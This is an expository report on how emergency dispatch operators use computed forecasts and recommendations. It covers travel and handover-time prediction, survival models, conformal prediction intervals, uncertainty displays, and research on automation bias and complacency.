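# Computer forecasts and recommendations in emergency dispatch: how operators use them and how to design them

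## How emergency dispatch works and where computed advice enters

Emergency dispatch is the work of answering calls to an emergency number, judging how urgent each one is and sending help. Staff in dispatch centres speak to callers, keep in touch with crews and follow vehicles on a map. In a growing number of centres they also see computed advice on their screens, such as an estimate of how long an ambulance will take, the chance that a patient is in cardiac arrest or a suggestion of which vehicle to send. Usually a person still decides, often within seconds and with other callers waiting, so the value of the advice depends on how that person uses it as well as on how accurate it is.

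Böbel, Verhoeven and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, report that the ambulance service of the Danish capital region covers 1.9 million people and handles 130,000 emergency calls and 300,000 emergency ambulance missions a year. Another 1.2 million calls go to its medical helpline.

### One call, from pickup to a free ambulance

Suppose a man in southern Sweden rings 112, the emergency number, because his mother has chest pain. National rules give SOS Alarm, the publicly owned company that runs the number, eight seconds to answer. *Health care pathways described by care-seekers following a call* explains that if the first centre does not answer in that time, the call moves to another, so the man may reach a call-taker in the far north. A call-taker questions the caller and classifies the emergency, first finding out whether the patient is conscious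 and breathing, and where she is. Swedish call-takers need no medical education. They train for six months before certification and recertify every year, and in some centres they can consult a nurse or a physician.

Other countries arrange this first step differently. In the United States, the 911 system automatically attaches a name and location to a call, then connects it to a call-taker. In Denmark, the police answer 112 and pass medical calls to a regional centre, where nurses and paramedics question the caller.

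Once the call has a priority, the dispatcher chooses which unit goes to which incident. In some centres the same person also takes the calls, and this report uses "operator" for anyone in either role who receives computed advice. In Sweden, call-taking is national and ambulance dispatch is local, so the call-taker and dispatcher may work in different cities, according to *Stewarding scarce response capacity* (Hill, Lederman and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 13 Swedish dispatchers. Copenhagen has a similar division. Its "medical dispatchers" assess patients, so this report counts them as call-takers, and its "technical dispatchers" send the vehicles.

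Dispatchers use a computer-aided dispatch system, software that lists incidents, tracks vehicles and records decisions. A Canberra dispatcher describes one in the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*. Terminals in the ambulances feed a live map, and the dispatcher can see where every crew is and how long it has been on a job or at hospital. Experienced paramedics in the same room assess clinical priority, and a coordinator oversees the shift.

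Dispatchers typically choose a unit in a few seconds, or longer if they are busy, according to *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020), which bases the figure on conversations with US fire departments. Meanwhile, the call-taker may be coaching the caller through chest compressions. If no ambulance is free, the call joins a queue. Swedish dispatchers call theirs the *väntrum*, or waiting room. It holds the medical calls below top priority, and staff repeatedly check whether any of the patients have got worse. Assignments can change even after an ambulance sets off. Canberra dispatchers, for example, will divert a crew from another job to a patient who is not breathing.

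At the scene, the crew makes most of the decisions. In one Danish region, paramedics can discharge a patient on the spot and can contact a physician about it, according to *Is non-conveyance solo-ambulances a useful mean to meet the increasing demand*. Otherwise they drive the patient to hospital and hand them over. Once the crew has finished, the dispatcher can send the ambulance to a new incident, even while it is returning to its station. Dispatchers told Hill and colleagues that they plan around when they expect crews to finish, and that one unexpected delay can disrupt the plan for the whole queue.

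### Scripts and priority levels

Many call-takers read their questions from a scripted protocol, in which each answer determines the next question and, eventually, the call's category and priority. One such script, the Medical Priority Dispatch System, is used in both England and Australia. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* describes an ambulance service covering 5.5 million people in South West England, where call-takers without clinical training use this system. Before starting the script, they ask whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is awake, and whether the breathing is noisy. They may not return to the first two questions, so a frightened relative's mistaken answer can go uncorrected for the rest of the call.

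Western Australia uses the same protocol and also doesn't require call-takers to have a clinical qualification. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* reports that 85 call-takers there handled 110,401 calls in the first half of 2021, or about 1,300 each. In Denmark, clinicians take the calls and use a less rigid tool, a national index that sorts complaints into 37 categories and helps them choose one of five urgency levels, A to E.

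Every method produces a priority level that everyone later in the process can act on. Hill and colleagues give the Swedish levels as dispatchers described them. The target times in minutes vary by region.

| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Immediately life-threatening | Fastest possible |
| 1B | Otherwise life-threatening, or potentially so | Immediate |
| 2A | Urgent | Prompt, normally without lights and sirens |
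| 2B | Urgent | Dispatcher can give more weight to available units and coverage |
| 3 | Less serious, or a transport | Can wait |
| 4 (some regions) | Patient needs transport lying down | Low priority |

Less urgent calls can be harder for dispatchers than the most urgent ones. One dispatcher described 2A as "a priority 1 without blue lights" and found it more stressful to have several 2A calls waiting at once. Those patients all have the same priority, so the dispatcher has to find another way to choose between them.

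### Three decisions that keep coming back

Operators repeatedly decide how urgent a call is, which unit to send, and where to keep idle units.

Call-takers have to judge urgency from what the caller is able to tell them. They can under-triage, giving the patient a lower priority than the condition warrants, or over-triage, giving a higher one. Over-triage can also cause harm, because it may tie up the last ambulance in the area. A statistical model trained on past calls could add an estimate of how likely the patient is to be in danger, perhaps by detecting a pattern in the conversation that the scripted questions don't cover. It could also help later, while patients wait in the queue. Hill and colleagues warn that waiting patients may become "invisible" and want decision support that shows when a patient's risk is rising.

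Choosing a unit is nearly trivial for the most serious calls. In Canberra, the rule for a Priority 1 call is to send the closest appropriate resource immediately. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) reports that emergency agencies always send the nearest unit because nobody can reliably tell from a call how severe an incident is, so they must assume it might be severe. The agencies also face legal constraints to the same effect. Under such a rule, a computer can contribute little beyond a better estimate of which unit is nearest in travel time.

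Dispatchers have more room to choose which ambulance to send when a call is below the top priority. Swedish dispatchers described a recurring dilemma over whether to send an ambulance that is 30 minutes away or wait for a closer one that should soon be free. Suppose the closer one is at a hospital eight minutes from the patient. Waiting gets help there sooner if that crew is free within 22 minutes. It also leaves the distant ambulance covering its own district. A forecast that the crew will be free in 15 minutes favours waiting, but if the handover takes 40, the patient waits 48 minutes instead of 30. The dispatcher therefore needs both the forecast and some idea of how wrong it could be. Dispatchers also weigh a crew's skills and how long it has been working.

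Dispatchers position idle units for calls that have not happened yet. If the nearest ambulance always goes, where ambulances wait largely determines which one is sent, so Pettet and colleagues concentrate on placement. With 20 ambulances and 30 waiting points, there are about 7 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, far too many for anyone to compare. Dispatchers rely on experience, and some in Sweden use planned, interruptible assignments to draw ambulances towards thinly covered areas. A model could forecast where calls are likely in the next few hours and search for good positions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write the task as choosing positions *y* to maximise *G*(*y* | *f*), where *f* is the forecast of incidents and *G* is whatever the service wants more of, such as area covered or speed of response. The service has to choose *G* separately, because the forecast only predicts incidents.

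### What the operator sees

Computed advice reaches the screen in one of four forms, and they leave the operator with quite different amounts of work.

A duration is an estimate in minutes, for example that a crew will be free in 15 minutes. It is the easiest kind of advice to check, because the actual time is known within the hour. It also leaves the decision to the dispatcher, who can accept the estimate and still send the distant ambulance.

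A probability is harder to use. A 10% chance of cardiac arrest does not by itself settle whether to send a second crew, because that also depends on how much harm a missed arrest would do and what else the crew could be doing. A single case also cannot show that the estimate was wrong, since a patient with a 10% chance of arrest may still be in arrest. Designers often spare the operator the calculation by showing an alert when the probability is above a chosen threshold, which means that whoever set the threshold has already made part of the decision.

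A ranking puts things in order, such as waiting patients by risk. Emergency responders told Pettet and colleagues that ranking stretches of road by relative accident risk was useful when placing resources. But a ranking doesn't show how much the items differ, so the first and second may be nearly equal or far apart. That difference matters a good deal when there is only one ambulance to send.

A recommended action, such as "send unit 12", is the quickest kind of advice to follow and the hardest to examine, because it combines forecasts, rules and a view of what the service should maximise. A dispatcher who knows that unit 12 has been working for eleven hours has to guess whether the software took this into account.

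The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system advises and a person makes or approves the decision. As the Canberra dispatcher says, "it doesn't make the decision for you – it just supports it". But approving a decision is different from making one, and may involve no more than pressing a key. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own checking, which leads to errors when the advice is wrong or absent. An override is an operator's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. It can protect a patient from bad advice or deprive one of good advice, so a count of overrides is of little use until somebody checks how the cases turned out.

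Some centres already automate certain dispatches. The Swedish dispatchers liked the speed but objected to automation for calls where the words alone may mislead. One named psychiatric calls, suicide and assault as cases in which "you may need to listen". Hill and colleagues conclude that automation should be selective, with such calls going to a person first.

### How widely centres use AI, and for what

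In the most recent adoption figure, which is for the United States, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reported this in December 2026 for the trade outlet EMS1, from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share with a working system must be lower, possibly much lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

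Much of the reporting on AI in 911 centres also concerns those routine tasks. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives examples. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024. The New Orleans centre uses automatic translation, which CISA credits with making call processing 70% faster because there is no wait for an interpreter. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40% of calls on administrative lines. Staff shortages are a large part of the appeal, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026).

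Public argument has also been mostly about this call handling. In August 2026, New Orleans had to explain that it was not replacing its call-takers. *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the city's software can answer a call only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already on record, and that it transfers the caller to a person if the call is about anything else. In Onondaga County, New York, a union has sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (*Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026).

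A transcript gives the call-taker the caller's words, and a chatbot on the administrative line reduces workload, but neither indicates how sick the patient is or advises which ambulance to send. Transcription can, however, be combined with a judgement about urgency. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software scans live calls for keywords and alerts a supervisor to critical incidents.

Some centres use AI during emergency calls. The dispatch agency for Snohomish County, near Seattle, is giving its staff an on-screen assistant that monitors their conversations with callers, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that the department started without addressing a 2019 memo's warning of possible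 bias linked to accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called on the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

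## Predicting how long a journey or an incident will take

Dispatchers estimate durations in their heads whenever they plan around a crew that should soon be free. Software can use thousands of past cases to predict how long a journey, a stage of the response or a whole incident will take. It can also estimate how far off each prediction may be, which matters most when the predictions for two options are close.

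### The stages of an incident

*Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) divides response time into activation, travel and "vertical access", the time a crew needs to get from the street to the patient's floor. It treats travel as the main uncertainty because dispatch centres can often control activation closely. Later stages are uncertain too. For example, *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that hospitals sometimes turn ambulances away.

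| Stage | Ends when | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Call handling | The dispatcher knows enough to assign a unit | Whether to alert a crew before the questions are over |
| Turnout | The vehicle moves | Whether to prefer a crew on the road to one at its station |
| Travel | The vehicle arrives | Which unit can get there first |
| Time on scene | The crew leaves or closes the case | Whether to count on this crew for the next call |
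| Transport and hospital handover | The crew is free | Whether to wait for this crew or send a more distant one |
| Clearance (roads and railways) | Traffic runs normally again | Whether to set up a detour or a replacement service |

For the most urgent calls, the choice of unit depends mainly on travel time, and simple rules can pick the wrong unit. In a simulation reported in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, a fixed rule based on the caller's region picked the best depot in only about 56% of runs.

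For less urgent calls, the later stages of an incident can matter more, because the dispatcher may prefer to wait for a closer crew that is still busy. *Real-time Dispatching and Relocation of Emergency Service Engineers* (2019) mentions research on dispatch rules that can wait for a busy unit to finish even when an idle one is available. These rules work well only if the forecast of when the busy unit will finish is accurate.

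### Why the average misleads

Half of the ambulance trips in a dataset from Skåne, the southernmost region of Sweden, took no more than 31 minutes, but 5% took more than 70 minutes and 1% took more than 94 (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*). Statisticians call this a long right tail, because the rare, very long trips stretch out to the right on a chart of durations.

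The durations of public transport disruptions in New York are even more skewed. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, collected 21,092 disruptions from the transit agency's alerts. The median duration was 13 minutes, the mean was 42.6 minutes, and the longest disruption lasted more than two and a half days.

Durations have this shape partly because delays can be much larger than time savings. An ambulance can beat its usual time by a few minutes at most, but a closed road can add half an hour. A chart of all disruptions also combines kinds of incident with quite different distributions. In New York, the median was 11 minutes for incidents involving passengers and 42 minutes for signal and switch problems. Some of the tail may come from recording errors. In Skåne, crews sometimes register a departure or an arrival late, which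 makes a normal trip look very long.

Most disruptions end well before the mean duration and a few last far longer, so the mean is a poor prediction for any single disruption. When Fang and colleagues predicted the mean for every disruption, they were within five minutes of the actual duration only 3% of the time. The median is usually a better single number, but it gives no indication of how long the longest disruptions last.

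### Predicting from what is known at the start

Regression models predict duration from facts the dispatcher has at the outset. Abid and colleagues used the origin and destination areas, the trip's priority, the day and hour, the road distance, and a travel time obtained from Google in advance. Their best model, a neural network, was off by 4.4 minutes on average. Two versions of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did almost as well, while a simpler polynomial regression was off by 8.0 minutes.

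The network's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 9.1 minutes. That is about twice the average error, so a minority of its forecasts must have been badly wrong.

Cleaning the records improved the results more than choosing between the best models did. Abid and colleagues removed trips between facilities that shared the same coordinates, and trips with an average speed below 5 or above 150 km/h. This removed 7.3% of the records and reduced the average error from 4.8 to 4.4 minutes. However, a trip's average speed is known only after it ends, so a live system would have to forecast some of the trips that the study left out, and its errors could be larger.

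Fang and colleagues trained language models to predict how long a disruption would last from the text of an alert, such as one about a train with a mechanical problem at a certain station. The training gave partial credit for predictions that were close. Their most precise model came within five minutes of the actual duration 47% of the time, compared with 35% for the best conventional method. But its average error was 40 minutes, compared with 31 for the conventional method, because some of its errors were very large. A dispatcher choosing between two nearly equal options might prefer the language model, but someone planning replacement buses for the evening would probably care more about avoiding very large errors.

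The end time that staff announce can also be wrong, though relying on it would be simpler. One night in March 2023, New York's transit agency announced a detour for roadworks until 5 a.m., and sent the all-clear at 9:23.

### Updating the forecast as time passes

Suppose a crew has been at a hospital for 20 minutes, and the average handover takes 24. On average, a crew in this position will need more than four more minutes, because the 24-minute figure includes quick handovers that ended before the 20-minute mark.

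Survival models deal with this problem. Medical researchers use them to study how long patients live, and they work equally well for incidents. If *T* is the incident's duration in minutes, the survival function *S*(*t*) = P(*T* ≥ *t*) is the chance that it lasts at least *t* minutes. The chance that an incident that has already lasted *t* minutes will last at least another *u* minutes is *S*(*t* + *u*) / *S*(*t*).

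In the example from the previous section, waiting for the closer ambulance would get help to the patient sooner only if its crew was free within 22 minutes. Suppose 40% of handovers last at least 20 minutes and 16% last at least 42. If the crew has already spent 20 minutes on its handover, the chance that it will need at least 22 more is 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%, so waiting has a 60% chance of being faster. That probability is far more useful than "four minutes", though whether it is high enough to justify waiting depends on the patient.

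Duration models often use the hazard, the rate at which incidents end at time *t* among those that have lasted that long. It is λ(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t*), where *f* is the probability density of durations and *S*(*t*) is the probability that an incident lasts longer than *t*. Researchers often fit a log-normal curve to incident durations, which gives a hazard that rises and then falls. Under that curve, an incident that has lasted much longer than usual becomes less and less likely to end in the next few minutes.

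Two classic models differ in how an incident's features change the forecast. Cox regression multiplies the hazard, the rate at which ongoing incidents end at time *t*: λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) exp(*xᵢ* · β), where λ₀ is the hazard for a baseline case, *xᵢ* lists the features of incident *i*, and β holds their weights. The accelerated failure time model lengthens or shortens the duration itself: log *Tᵢ* = τ₀ + *xᵢ* · β + εᵢ, where τ₀ is a constant and εᵢ is random noise. Under this model, a blocked lane might make an incident last 40% longer, whatever its other features. Newer methods such as random survival forests, which average many decision trees, don't assume a particular shape for the survival curve.

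Kalair and Connaughton (2021), in *Dynamic and interpretable hazard-based models of traffic incident durations*, compared models for predicting how long incidents last on the M25, the motorway around London. They trained the models on 4,415 incidents and tested them on another 2,011. They counted an incident as over only when traffic speed had returned to near normal for that time of the week and stayed there for three minutes. Drivers care about when traffic returns to normal, but a recovery crew may be free much earlier.

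Forecasts made at the start were rough. For incidents that lasted over an hour, the typical error was 37% to 41% of the true duration, depending on the model. A 40% error on a 90-minute incident is 36 minutes. The models were somewhat better at putting incidents in order. Given two incidents, they picked the one that would end first 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kalair and Connaughton then updated the forecasts as an incident continued. One approach, landmarking, uses a separate model for each of several moments, such as 15, 30 and 60 minutes in, each trained only on incidents still going at that point. Another feeds the latest minutes of road sensor data into a neural network, which learns which patterns in speed and flow suggest a recovery. Halfway through an incident, the best network's error had fallen to 21.6%, and the networks kept improving after that, while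 the landmarking models levelled off.

Halfway through an incident is an awkward point at which to measure forecast accuracy, though, because operators don't know when they have reached it. England's national traffic information service also uses the midpoint in its target, which is an average error below 35% for incidents longer than an hour. Kalair and Connaughton point out that a system that always predicted double the elapsed time would get a perfect score and be useless. A fairer test would check forecasts at fixed times, such as 15 minutes after the first report, since operators can act on those.

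Operators can also supply the new information themselves. *Knowledge-Based System for Estimating Incident Clearance Duration for Maryland I-95* describes a rule-based system that gives a range of clearance times with a confidence level. Users can revise this estimate as reports come in from the road.

### Adding a range with conformal prediction

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is a way to add one to the forecasts of almost any model. It measures how wrong the model was on past cases that it had not learned from, and assumes that future errors will be similar. Abid and colleagues applied it to the Skåne trips as follows:

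1. They used 70% of the 20,738 trips to train the model *f*, and set aside 15% for calibration and 15% for the final test.
2. For each of the *n* calibration trips, they compared the actual time *yᵢ* with the forecast *f*(*xᵢ*) and recorded the size of the error, *rᵢ* = |*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)|.
3. They sorted these errors from smallest to largest and took the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of misses they would tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin, *q̂*.
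4. For each new trip, the interval runs from *f*(*x*) − *q̂* to *f*(*x*) + *q̂*.

They chose α = 0.10, for 90% coverage. With roughly 3,110 calibration trips, the margin was about the 2,800th smallest error, or 8.8 minutes, so a forecast of 36 minutes becomes a range of 27.2 to 44.8 minutes.

The method works because, if the new trip comes from the same pool as the calibration trips, its error is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions when all the errors are sorted together. The chance that it is no larger than the error in position *k* is therefore at least *k* / (*n* + 1), and *k* is chosen in step 3 to make this at least 90%. The errors need not follow a bell curve, which helps when durations have long tails.

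But the trips do have to come from the same pool, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The Skåne trips date from 2020 and 2021. If roads, traffic or hospitals have changed since then, the guarantee no longer holds and a centre would need to recalibrate on recent trips.

The guarantee also holds only on average. On the test trips, the intervals contained the true time in 89.1% of cases, close to the 90% target. For the longest quarter of trips, however, coverage was only about 83%, because errors grow with distance while the margin stays fixed at 8.8 minutes. For short trips, the same margin is too wide. A 10-minute forecast becomes a range of 1.2 to 18.8 minutes, which is of little help in choosing an ambulance. Calculating a separate margin for each priority level did not solve the problem, because trips of the same priority can be short or long.

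Conformalised quantile regression did much better. It trains models to predict a low and a high value for each trip, so a long or unpredictable journey gets a wider range from the start. It then uses the calibration trips to correct the ranges if they are too narrow or too wide. Coverage stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four distance groups. The intervals were somewhat wider on average, at 20.8 minutes instead of 17.6, but this seems worthwhile because the extra width goes mainly to the trips that need it.

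Most of the 20,738 trips (14,421) were routine or less time-critical, and only 2,345 were emergencies. Coverage was between about 86% and 92% at every priority level, so there is no sign that the method fails for emergencies. But even the emergency trips took 30 minutes on average, so a centre that wants to compare ambulances five or ten minutes away would need to check the intervals on trips of that length.

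Abid and colleagues give an example of how a range could change a decision. Ambulance A is forecast to arrive in 10 ± 5 minutes and ambulance B in 11 ± 1, and the service wants somebody there within 12 minutes. A dispatcher who saw only the single-number forecasts would send A. The ranges make B look safer, because B's ends at 12 minutes and A's extends to 15. If these are 90% intervals and the errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 25% chance of missing the limit and B about 5%.

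The result in this example depends heavily on the 12-minute limit. Under the same assumptions, A would still arrive before B about 63% of the time, and patients can get worse before minute 12. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* cites an estimate that survival from cardiac arrest is about 49% with immediate resuscitation and 22% after a four-minute delay. For such a patient, A might well be the better choice, since it should arrive a minute earlier on average. A dispatcher could also send both, an option that belongs with the rules for recommending ambulances. The dispatcher can use the range to judge how risky each choice is, but the service has to decide whether to aim for a target or to save time on average.

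### How people use a time estimate

All the results from Skåne come from past trips, and no dispatcher has used the intervals to make a decision. Abid and colleagues say the next step is a trial with dispatchers.

Traffic control centres are ahead, at least in showing forecasts to operators. Maryland's highway agency, MDOT SHA, built a tool to predict how long crews will take to clear an incident. The agency says operators had previously relied on their own knowledge and experience to judge whether a detour was worthwhile. Its *Development of a Traffic Management Decision Support Tool* (2021) reports 80% to 85% accuracy for the forecasts on five highways, but no test of whether operators make better decisions with them. The agency left duration out of the severity score that helps operators allocate resources because it could not estimate duration reliably across the whole state.

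The controlled evidence on decisions comes from people who are not dispatchers. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested online workers deciding when to leave for a bus. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested psychology students deciding whether to salt icy roads. The participants had one task at a time and small sums of money at stake, so the results are better evidence about how people read forecasts than about what would happen in a busy dispatch centre.

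Even a single number has a strong effect on people's judgement, because they tend to stay close to a number they have seen. This tendency is called anchoring. Researchers often measure it as a weight *w*, where the final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the person's own estimate plus *w* times the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with a pathology task, found a weight of 0.44 on an AI system's number, with similar weights of 0.41 and 0.48 in two conditions that differed in time pressure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a weight of 0.65 for forecasts from a company's AI system and 0.55 for those from a human expert, but it had only 69 participants and wide margins of error.

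Weights of this size could easily change a dispatch decision. Suppose waiting for the closer ambulance is better than sending a distant one only if the closer crew is free within 22 minutes. A dispatcher who expects the handover to take another 30 minutes, and then sees a forecast of 15, would settle on about 23 minutes with a weight of 0.44 on the forecast and send the distant ambulance. With a weight of 0.65, the dispatcher would settle on about 20 minutes and wait for the closer one.

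It is sensible for dispatchers to move their estimates towards the forecast if it is usually better than their own guess. But a bare "15 minutes" looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar handovers or almost none, so dispatchers can't tell when to give it less weight.

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they are shown how uncertain a prediction is. Their 408 participants each made up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent at home and at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. After each decision, they found out when the bus had come. Some saw only a predicted arrival time. Others saw a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later, a bar marking the likely range, or one of several kinds of chart. The researchers compared each choice's average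 payoff with that of the best possible choice.

A chart made of 50 dots worked best. Each dot stands for a 2% chance, so people can work out the risk of missing the bus by counting the dots before a given time. By the end, people using it made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent, which may matter more in a service that aims to treat similar patients alike.

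Some other displays came close, including a chart with 20 dots and a curve giving the chance of still catching the bus at each possible time. Sentences were less dependable. Those based on a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as the 20 dots, but people who read one based on 85% did about as well as those with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single percentage may not suit the decision, whereas a chart lets people find the percentage they need. Bars showing the likely range also did poorly, which is a concern for dispatch centres because the Skåne method produces a range. A survival model gives the chance of every possible duration, so its forecasts would be easy to show as dots.

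This experiment alone is too little evidence for choosing a display for dispatchers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) advises against generalizing from any single experiment about which level of coverage works best for people. A dispatcher with several calls waiting also may not have the few seconds that bus riders can take to count dots.

LeClerc's experiment compared information about uncertainty with direct advice. Over 120 simulated winter days, students decided whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The cheapest policy in the long run is to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, a third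 saw it as a number of days out of 100, and the fourth got a recommendation to salt or not.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Average cost per decision above the best policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 |
| A recommendation | $293 |
| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 |
| Chance of freezing as days out of 100 | $205 |

Both groups that saw the chance of freezing did significantly better than the group that saw only the temperature. The group that got recommendations did not, even though the recommendations followed the 17% rule exactly, so a student who always obeyed them would have made no mistakes. These students didn't know how the software reached its advice, and they trusted its forecasts hardly more than the temperature alone.

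These figures cover only the 150 students who began with fairly accurate forecasts and got worse ones later, and LeClerc left out half of the simulated months because many students had run out of money by the end. The other 134 students got the inaccurate forecasts first, and for them, seeing the chance of freezing made no significant difference. Even after the forecasts improved, they made worse decisions than the students who had started with accurate ones, and rated their trust at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 in the first group. A dispatch centre that introduces a forecast before it works well could have the same problem, and fixing the model later may not be enough to restore its dispatchers' trust.

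## Why operators follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice

Operators can follow computed advice when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. LeClerc's students dismissed right advice when they departed from salting recommendations that followed the best policy exactly. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which pilots followed wrong advice. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75% followed its instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

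### Commission and omission errors

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes two kinds of error to automation bias, in which people let the system's cues replace their own checking. The pilots made a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error means missing a problem because the system gave no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the advice was available, so an operator who follows a wrong forecast with nothing to contradict it is not showing automation bias.

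The same wrong advice can lead to either error. Suppose a man calls because his father, a 70-year-old diabetic, has become weak and sweaty and has an aching jaw. These can be signs of a heart attack, but the software labels the call "low priority", perhaps because nobody mentioned chest pain. In this centre, one operator both takes the call and sends the ambulance.

If she looks at the label and doesn't go back over the son's answers, she may make a commission error by coding the call as level 3, which can wait.

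Suppose she does go over the answers, and codes the call as 2A, which is urgent. No ambulance is free, so the father joins the queue. The queue screen highlights any patient the software rates as high risk, and because of the label, the father's row stays plain. Ten minutes later the son rings back and tells a colleague that his father is struggling to breathe, and the colleague types this into the notes. If the operator checks only the highlighted rows, she won't see the note. That is an omission error, because she took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing had changed.

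In both versions, the evidence was already on her screen. She would have avoided the commission error if she had read the son's answers, and the omission error if she had opened the notes.

### How often people make these errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who flew simplified flights on a computer. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail, and said the gauges and the map were always right.

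Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
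|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus their other scores. The unaided students made hardly any mistakes on the events where the aid did harm, but the students with the aid still did better overall because it helped with so many of the other 88 events.

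These averages also allow a rough estimate of how often the aid could fail before students would do better without it. Each event it handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. The aid failed on 12% of events in the experiment. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would disappear at a failure rate of about 20%. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a dispatch centre a missed cardiac arrest matters far more than a slightly late response to a sprained ankle. An aid that fails mainly on the sickest patients could therefore do net harm at a much lower failure rate.

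Professionals make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment, 28 specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 answers given with AI, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right switched to the wrong side in line with a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI led a specialist to correct a mistake. Although more of these switches did harm than good, the specialists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI.

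That 7% is a share of all the answers, including those where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, specialists must have given in to it more than 7% of the time. But people who estimate something twice often give different answers, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without the advice.

### Complacency and competing tasks

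Complacency is the tendency to check the raw information less often because the automation usually works. Students in Skitka's experiment had an obvious reason to do this. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds in the red zone, so a student had to look at least every 10 seconds to be sure of catching every event. The aid missed only four gauge events in 67 minutes of flying. A student who kept looking would have needed about 100 glances for each missed event, and every glance took attention away from the joystick.

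Human-factors researchers have traditionally linked complacency to doing several tasks at once. Someone with nothing else to do loses little by watching the gauges, but when there is other work, checking takes time away from it, and a reliable system makes checking seem like a waste of time. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, a review of decision support in healthcare, describe the resulting complacency as partly "learned carelessness". People turn their attention elsewhere, usually nothing goes wrong, and so they check less and less.

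Heavy workload alone can't explain the omission errors, though. Skitka's unaided students had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing. The errors appeared when students had both competing work and an aid that seemed to do the monitoring for them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People who regularly see a system fail have a reason to keep checking it. As a dispatch centre's software improves, its staff may therefore become worse at catching the remaining errors, even as the total number of errors falls.

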